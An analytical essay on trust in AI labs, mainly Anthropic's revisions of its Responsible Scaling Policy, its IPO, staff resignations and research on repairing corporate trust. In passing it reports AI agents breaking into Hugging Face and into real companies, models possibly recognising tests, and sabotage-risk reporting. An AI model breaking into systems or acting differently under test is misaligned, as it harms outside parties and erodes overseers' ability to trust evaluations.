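In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. A lab that defines the next level only after building a more capable model can always set the threshold just above that model's capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 protections. Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete reported the same day that the company had still not defined Level 4.

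Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for Level 4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked. Anthropic had recorded dropping this promise in its list of changes for March 2025 but had not pointed it out on its main version history page.

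The other change came on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release. The Level 3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It said the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it shortly before the standard first applied. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had decided the protection was unnecessary or had realised it wouldn't be ready.

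Other evidence from this period favours Anthropic. The company gave Opus 4 the Level 3 protections although it had not established that the model needed them. In October 2024, it had also voluntarily disclosed small failures to follow its own policy, which are recorded in Anthropic's update log (2026). One was finishing a round of tests three days late. A company that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to mention this. However, the admission did Anthropic almost no harm, and the company responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

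### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards to the second group. For example, if a lab's models could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic now recommends that the lab protect those models from theft by well-resourced attackers, probably including some states. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

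Anthropic kept its Level 3 protections, a senior officer in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It promised not to use exit agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

The additions were mostly about disclosure. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals.

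Version 3.0 also contains a narrower promise to delay "highly capable" models, which Anthropic then defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but not to delay.

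The table compares the old escape clause with the new promise for a highly capable model that lacks adequate safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One has passed the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | May go ahead |
| None is close, and the evidence is clear | Must wait | Must wait |
| It can't tell how close they are | Must wait | May go ahead |

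The last row matters most because labs keep their progress secret, so Anthropic will often be unsure how far along its rivals are. Williams and Freund describe the difference between the old and new policies as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

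### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that safety is a collective action problem, in which one lab's restraint does little good unless other labs show it too. It wrote that if careful labs stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful labs would lose their chance to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

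This argument supports having an escape clause, but version 2 already had one. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". To justify the rewrite, Anthropic needed to explain why the old clause was inadequate.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping the pledge in its announcement. It had expected everyone to see the danger when a model reached one of its thresholds, but it turned out to be hard to tell when a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Governments had also done less than it hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company, since the research organisation RAND had judged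 the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't reached a high threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Using the escape clause would have similarly tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. An honest statement that a model is dangerous may be more useful to the public than a pledge to pause that leads the company to call the model safe.

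Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from an implied promise to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expected some people to be upset at losing the feeling that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He thought it was a mistake to make binding promises about a technology nobody yet understood, because a company could easily commit itself to the wrong thing.

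### Did Anthropic let people think the pledge was binding?

Mowshowitz's most serious charge concerns what Anthropic's staff told people about the policy. When a critic complained online that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he added that they had told him to hold Anthropic accountable for it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose view he considered consistent over time. Another commenter disputed this, noting that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

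People acted on Anthropic's assurances about the pause pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If so, Anthropic got much of the benefit of a binding promise while remaining free to drop it.

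Hubinger replied that he had meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the first version of the policy and many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but saw no evidence that it had led to worse regulation.

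Thomas also said that Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Four months later, the company published version 2.2 with its "public commitment" intact. These discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz says the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. But for more than a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that Anthropic's staff were already discussing replacing.

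The assurances may have been honest mistakes, because no version of the policy explained exactly what "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend. Habryka doubts this, since some of the people who gave the assurances had helped write the policy. The evidence can't settle what they believed. Either way, outsiders should give little weight to an employee's informal account of what a company will do unless the written policy supports it.

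### Did Anthropic drop the pledge when it became expensive?

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to produce a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

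Removing the threshold saved Anthropic little work in the short term, even though it looks like moving a line as a model approaches it. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each major new model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day. The change saved more in the long term, because the old policy might eventually have required security that Anthropic could not build. The company acknowledged the timing when it wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

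Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI labs, says that companies which promise to do something safe but expensive later always "renege as soon as the bill comes due", with a partial exception for DeepMind's founder. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is arguably another exception. But the pause pledge fits Yudkowsky's rule well, because Anthropic kept it while it required no sacrifice, then removed it before it could require a large one.

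Mikhail Samin, who directs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, had warned in November 2025 that Anthropic's leaders treated the policy more as a way of communicating than as rules to follow even when inconvenient. He pointed out that Anthropic had deleted its promise to plan its finances for a pause without announcing the change. He also argued that a company that honestly changes its mind as it learns should sometimes become stricter and sometimes looser, but that Anthropic's changes nearly always made it more like an ordinary competitor.

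Samin's argument deserves weight, especially since the largest loosening of the policy came three months after he made it. But the loosening could also have an innocent explanation. If Anthropic made the first version too strict because it knew too little, later corrections would mostly loosen it. Several later changes also made the company easier to check, such as the addition of reports on models it uses only internally. However, those changes increased disclosure, while Samin was concerned about restraint.

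### Permission for other labs

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. Many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the lab best known for caution says that a unilateral pause is unrealistic, safety teams at other companies will find it harder to argue for one.

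The timing only partly supports this worry. Six weeks after version 3.0 appeared, Meta softened its own pledge to stop, but it may have already planned the change. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic could fairly say that it was following a trend rather than starting one, but that defence weakens its claim to pull the industry toward stronger commitments.

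Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting, but feared that without fixed thresholds to set off an alarm, the risk might rise so gradually that no single moment would prompt anyone to act.

### Broken, revised or never binding?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic built or released a model while the policy required it to pause. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the pledge and told the public before relying on the change, so by the policy's written terms this was an announced weakening. The promise to define Level 4 in advance is a worse case, because Anthropic removed it with little notice and then released the kind of model that the definition was supposed to precede.

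The escape clause also made the pledge weaker than it looked, but Version 2 still bound Anthropic when its rivals were well behind, when they were comparably careful, and when Anthropic couldn't tell whether either was true. Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic gave something up when it became willing to cross a threshold first.

How much the rewrite should have lowered someone's confidence that Anthropic would pause depends on whether they knew about the escape clause. In a hypothetical example, two people each think there is a 60% chance that Anthropic would pause if its policy required it to. The first has never heard of the clause, so they put the chance of a pause at 60% if a dangerous model ever lacks its safeguards. The second knows the clause and thinks there is only a 30% chance that Anthropic would still be bound in that situation, so their estimate is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Under version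 3.0, both might see a 10% chance that Anthropic will have a clear enough lead to be bound, which makes the chance of a required pause 6%. The first person's estimate falls by 54 percentage points and the second's by 12.

In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion from before the policy's rewrite, one participant argued that the policy did not strictly require pausing, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and that the policy's presentation had misled people concerned about AI safety. Williams and Freund also thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason they minded the pledge's removal less than others did. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think it better for a lab to be honest about its limits than to maintain a pledge it won't follow.

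Despite their critical tone, Mowshowitz and Habryka agree with much of this. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. They argue that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it. If companies faced no penalty for breaking bad promises, they could make them freely and benefit until the time came to keep them.

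Anthropic has shown that it will revise a promise restricting what it may build if it comes to believe that keeping the promise would do more harm than good. Outsiders should therefore treat such promises as forecasts of what Anthropic's leaders will think best at the time. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now makes "no commitments, only statements of intent". He is right about these promises, but he goes too far in including the rest. The company still uses the language of commitment for its reports and governance, and it would plainly be in breach if it stopped publishing the reports.

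### What Anthropic has delivered since

Anthropic has largely kept to its new disclosure programme. It published a Risk Report with version 3.0 and another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, roughly within the promised three to six months. In the August report, Anthropic breaks its case for safety into separate claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can challenge this argument more easily than a simple assurance that the models are safe.

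By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, to launch ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Neither was very demanding. A third, harder goal was to build an internal method that would match everyone in its public reward scheme combined at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that this goal was completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The company tested an automated system against the results of reward schemes it ran between April and September. Because Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, this is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of success. Anthropic has since added a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic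 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and its policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. In April, Anthropic strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause even when no rule required it to.

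Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), however, reduced staff access to unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised these reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, so that they could object if the public version was misleading. Less than five months later, Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly edited version for the rest. It said a growing company needed to restrict its most sensitive information. That is reasonable, but fewer people will be able to notice if the public version omits something important.

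Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Using AI to keep progress steady does not count. Anthropic still told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold by itself.

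This declaration is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's argument about incentives. Anthropic no longer faced an automatic pause, and it announced that it had crossed the threshold when it could have kept calling the crossing uncertain. Securities law could also explain the announcement, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and could face liability for hiding an important risk. The declaration also brings into force Anthropic's new promise to submit its Risk Reports to at least one disinterested outside expert. The next report is due by about February 2027.

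### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, eight days after that declaration, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It lists more than ninety signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Samin. Campaigners for a halt to AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to speed it up, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

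A list this varied shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one faction. The list adds little evidence about the company's conduct, because the signatories were mostly judging the same public record and a few have worked for its competitors. The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic did quietly drop its promise to define Level 4, but it announced the end of the pause pledge and explained it at length.

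Dario Amodei defended the company's record in an essay later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He admitted "many mistakes" but said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also argued that the industry now had to slow down, and proposed laws to make it do so. Williams and Freund had asked for this in the spring, saying that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

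Along with the essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause was set at six weeks, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

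After version 3.0, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is a long time in a market where major models appear every few months, but it is hardly an extended pause, and it applies to release rather than training. Anthropic also did not present the delay as required by its policy. The delay should therefore increase trust in the company's intentions more than in its promises, much as its decision to restrict Mythos did earlier in the year, when the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. If the safeguards are still not ready in January and a rival has released a comparable model, Anthropic will face the choice that the 2023 pledge was supposed to settle in advance.

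## Who stops trusting a lab, and can trust be won back?

Investors, users, employees, officials and rival companies depend on an AI lab for different things, so a lab may lose one group's trust after a lapse and keep another's. An investor can lose faith in a lab's honesty and still expect its profits to grow, while a safety researcher with the same doubts may resign. A group's reaction is often better evidence of what it wants from the lab than of whether the lab will keep its safety promises.

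### What makes investors sell

*Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) opens with scandals at two car makers. In April 2014, General Motors (GM) faced legal action over faulty ignition switches that it had known about for over a decade and that investigators linked to 124 deaths. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in nearly half a million diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. According to the paper, Volkswagen's share price fell by 50% in a week and GM's by only 1.8%.

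The figure for Volkswagen is too high. Its most widely traded shares fell from about €160 to under €110 that week, a loss of roughly a third. That is still many times GM's loss, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because GM had begun recalling the cars in February and investors already knew about much of the problem by April.

To explain such differences, Carberry and his co-authors studied 345 acts of misconduct in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium between 1995 and 2005. The acts ranged from accounting fraud and bribery to environmental and human rights violations. Share prices fell further when the first press reports gave clear and credible information that the misconduct had happened, that the firm was responsible and that the cause lay deep in the organisation. When the press blamed the company rather than particular people, prices fell less if there were signs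 that the company could put things right.

Investors therefore seem to treat misconduct mainly as evidence about future profits. They worry that customers, lenders and suppliers will expect to be cheated and will demand better terms. Earlier research reviewed by Carberry and colleagues found that investors react more strongly when a firm harms its customers or employees than when it harms the environment. If that pattern holds for AI labs, a lab that leaked its customers' data would lose more of its value than one that skipped a test for biological weapons risks, because most of the people endangered by skipping the test don't do business with the lab.

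Because clear information matters, a lab also has a reason to be vague. If it keeps an accusation confusing for the first few days, its share price may fall less, even though its evasiveness should make an informed outsider more suspicious.

### Anthropic's share offering

Investors had warnings about Anthropic before they bought its shares. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office advises the city's pension funds, had urged the company to pause its offering until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic unsafe.

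Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 a share the same day, above the range it had proposed, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, although worries about AI had pushed the main American stock indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

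None of this shows that investors believed Anthropic's safety claims. A share price reflects expected profits, and someone who thinks Anthropic will drop any promise that threatens its revenue has a reason to pay more for the shares. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Investors who read it that way did not expect Anthropic to pause on its own.

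The statement's effect on the share price is also impossible to measure, because an event study requires a price from before the news, and Anthropic's shares had no public market price until the following day. The first-day rise of 17% is a poor substitute, because banks usually price new shares below what the market will pay. The economist Jay Ritter calculates that American offerings since 1980 have gained an average of about 18% on their first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, so many buyers may simply have wanted a stake in the industry.

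A failed offering would have been just as hard to interpret. Some investors might have stayed away because they distrusted Anthropic, and others because they believed it would keep a profitable model off the market.

The new shareholders also have little power over safety decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect another three in votes that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote, but the nomination needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the listing could still help outsiders, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to answer them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the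 real test would come when public benefit became costly.

### What the public thinks

Only 15% of respondents to the June survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, which suggests that Americans were already wary of them before the autumn's disputes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI's development than stop it.

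These polls measure fear of AI and support for oversight better than they measure trust in any one lab. Someone can favour independent standards while thinking that most labs are honest. Even questions about trust often cover the whole industry. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies", so its results can't show whether people trust labs with better records more.

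Evidence that any lapse changed public opinion is hard to find. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. OpenAI's exit agreements and the collapse of its Superalignment team became news during that period. The surveys covered businesses of every kind, so a fall in trust in OpenAI might not show up in the results. Still, the wider public may have barely noticed events that dominated discussion among AI researchers.

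### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees know more about a lab than investors or the public, and resigning usually means giving up a very well-paid job. In February 2026, several researchers responsible for safety guardrails left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week and warned publicly of the risks, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. They left before Anthropic announced the end of its pause pledge, so they were not responding to it.

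Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was more informative because he had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, but he gave a different reason for each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as careful. If he is right, better leadership might help OpenAI, but Anthropic would remain under pressure as long as its rivals kept going.

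Two senior researchers still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of several labs had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development.

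Hubinger's and Marks's statements are better evidence about the pressure on Anthropic than about its honesty, because neither accused the company of breaking a particular promise. Both made their statements under their own names, which suggests that staff feel free to discuss the danger. But Anthropic's chief executive discusses it too, and it would take more courage to report that the company had skipped a test.

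By November, the fear had spread to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anonymous sources can't establish how many of their colleagues agree. But if the sources are right, the labs will soon have to choose between withholding valuable models and releasing ones their own staff consider dangerous.

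Resignations can also raise average trust among a lab's staff, even if its conduct has got worse, because the employees with the most doubts may be the ones who leave. A lab that reports rising confidence among its staff should therefore also publish how many people left and why.

### Governments and rivals

In September 2026 the labs discovered they needed other people's trust even to be allowed to slow down. Over one weekend, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Critics attacked the idea within days. Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that distrust of the companies was the main obstacle to quick action.

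David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had also pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could keep them ahead. Other businesses feared losing access to cheap Chinese models, because China was unlikely to join a voluntary pause and American officials might respond by restricting those models.

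These objections would remain even if the labs had never broken a promise. The investor Gavin Baker said that Dario Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but that the rules "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker objected to how much power a few companies might gain. Some critics also stood to lose money from a slowdown, which gave them a reason to talk about distrust whether or not they felt it. Olson makes a good case that distrust hindered the proposal, but a cleaner record would have removed only part of that distrust.

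Some in the industry also distrusted those who might check the labs. Anthropic had suggested METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, as an outside evaluator. Sceptics pointed to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and said that competitors would never accept METR in that role.

A lab can also lose a government's trust by keeping to its principles. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. As Nolan reports, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals court panel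 upheld the designation in September and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The department concluded that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier, but the same events should reassure anyone who doubts that the company would ever accept a large loss for a principle.

British officials had reason for concern after the Financial Times reported that the UK AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The government, however, told City AM that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. The MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype, but "Either way, governments must now step in." Officials can act on his argument without first deciding whether the labs are sincere.

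### When one lab's lapse hurts the others

A careful lab can lose trust because of something a rival did. Economists call this a spillover. It happens because outsiders can't observe each firm well, so they judge it partly by the others. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study in which a drug recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more of its value than the company recalling them.

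In their study of the American chemical industry, Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm did more damage to the others after a major crisis. People who had ignored small accidents began to see them as signs of a dangerous industry. The damage shrank after the industry created a programme called Responsible Care, and accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry. A joint pledge by AI labs could likewise calm outsiders without making the labs safer.

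Volkswagen's fraud also hurt companies that regulators had not accused. Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that the scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars by roughly 100,000 vehicles, worth about $5 billion. Some buyers who abandoned Volkswagen chose these brands instead, but more people seem to have lost faith in German car makers as a group. Japanese and American companies competed with Volkswagen too, so the damage depended on which firms buyers thought were similar to it.

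Buyers who became suspicious of Mercedes in 2015 had reason to be, because there was a real possibility that German manufacturers faced the same technical problem and temptation. In 2020, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that it had also used illegal software in diesel vehicles, though it did not admit liability.

How much a lapse at one AI lab should lower trust in the others likewise depends on whether they share its cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was reasonable to suspect that other labs' tests were insecure too, and Anthropic soon disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies. OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' equity was one company's choice, so it was much weaker evidence about Anthropic or Google. A spokesperson who answers every accusation by saying the whole industry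 has the problem may protect one lab's reputation for honesty, but gives people a reason to distrust all of them.

### Apology or denial

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues, describes an experiment on repairing trust. Participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of understating a client's income on a tax return. In one version, the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough (a competence violation). In another, the accountant had broken the rules on purpose to please the client (an integrity violation). The accountant then either apologised or denied the accusation.

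An apology restored more trust than a denial after the competence violation, but a denial restored more after the integrity violation. An apology admits guilt and promises to do better. People readily believe that someone who lacked knowledge can learn, so the promise counts for more after a competence violation. When the charge is dishonesty, the admission counts for more, because people take one dishonest act as a sign of lasting bad character. If later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, having apologized worked better than having denied the charge.

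In a 2006 study, *When More Blame Is Better Than Less*, Kim and colleagues compared apologies that accepted full blame with apologies that partly blamed other people or circumstances. Accepting full blame worked better for competence violations, and sharing it worked better for integrity violations. A third study, from 2007, found that refusing to comment worked poorly in both cases because it neither disputed the guilt nor promised improvement.

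A dishonest lab could exploit these findings by denying that it lied and blaming competition for whatever it can't deny. Kim and colleagues measured how much participants trusted the accountant, but participants couldn't check whether that trust was deserved. An informed observer should give little weight to a denial that nobody can check. The denial is more credible if the lab also opens its records to an investigator, because a guilty lab would expect to be caught.

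In his apology for the exit agreements, Altman wrote "this is on me" and said he should have known about the threat to employees' equity but had not. He accepted blame for poor oversight but denied dishonesty, which the experiments suggest is the most effective combination. Company papers with his signature soon made the denial less convincing.

### How Siemens recovered

The German engineering company Siemens is one of the best-documented examples of recovery from serious dishonesty. Police raided its offices in November 2006, and investigators uncovered bribery on several continents. American regulators counted at least 4,283 bribes to officials between 2001 and 2007, worth about $1.4 billion. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to the American and German authorities.

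In 2007 Siemens appointed Peter Löscher as chief executive, the first outsider in the job. Löscher later wrote that within months he had replaced about 80% of the top level of executives, 70% of the next level and 40% of the level below. The company hired an American law firm to investigate, offered most employees an amnesty if they reported what they knew about the bribes, and added hundreds of compliance staff. Under the settlement, Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, monitored the company for four years.

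The amnesty is particularly good evidence of reform because it encouraged employees to reveal misconduct that the authorities might never have found. A company that only wanted the scandal to end would have had little reason to offer one. Siemens later helped expose a cartel it had belonged to, when it told Brazil's competition authority in 2013 about collusion over train contracts.

*Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Assländer, 2015) found that stricter rules helped persuade outsiders that Siemens was serious about changing, but employees were dissatisfied because the rules were hard to follow in practice. An AI lab could face the same problem if it reassured regulators with detailed procedures that its own safety researchers considered a waste of time.

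Siemens also had advantages that AI labs lack. Prosecutors could punish it heavily, so its managers had little choice but to cooperate. Bribery was illegal for its main Western competitors too, and some also faced prosecution. A company that stopped paying bribes could hope the law would restrain its rivals, but a lab that delays a dangerous model usually has no such assurance.

### What labs have done after their lapses

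AI labs have used most of the same remedies as Siemens, but seldom together.

| Lapse | What the lab said | What it changed | Who checked from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity | Withdrew the threat and released most former staff from the ban on criticism | Former staff could confirm their own release |
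| xAI's altered Grok prompts, 2025 | Blamed unauthorised changes | Published the prompts | Anyone could read them, but xAI later stopped posting updates |
| Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Said it was keeping its commitments | Published the report | No announced outside check |
| Anthropic's pirated books, settled in 2025 | Admitted no wrongdoing | Paid $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the files | A federal court |
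| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Published technical reports | Paused some training and added monitoring | METR |

The most convincing of these changes are the ones other people can confirm. OpenAI could not pretend to have released its former employees from the ban on criticism, because they would have known. Anthropic's payment was just as real, and it compensated authors, but it gave outsiders little evidence of how the company would behave the next time following the law was slow.

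Disclosing a problem is better evidence of good faith when a lab does it before anyone else finds the problem. Google's admission in 2026 that it had slightly changed a model after the final safety tests is therefore better evidence than the overdue report it published in 2025, when people were already complaining. xAI blamed its first prompt scandal partly on an employee who had come from OpenAI and, according to co-founder Igor Babuschkin, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. That might have been true, but a second unauthorised change three months later suggested xAI had not fixed its controls.

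OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack went furthest, combining disclosure with a pause and an outside investigation, but two later events weakened it. According to Nolan, the company told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. It may have fixed its safeguards by then, but outsiders had little time to check. A month later it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute involving their contact with METR. Siemens had promised to protect employees who helped its investigators, but OpenAI's remaining staff had reason to wonder whether they would get the same protection.

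## Which commitments can survive competition?

A lab's promise to hold back a dangerous model is hardest to keep when a rival is about to release one. Economists who have studied hard-to-keep promises find that whether people should believe one depends less on the character of whoever makes it than on what that person or company would lose by breaking it.

### When breaking a promise costs more than keeping it

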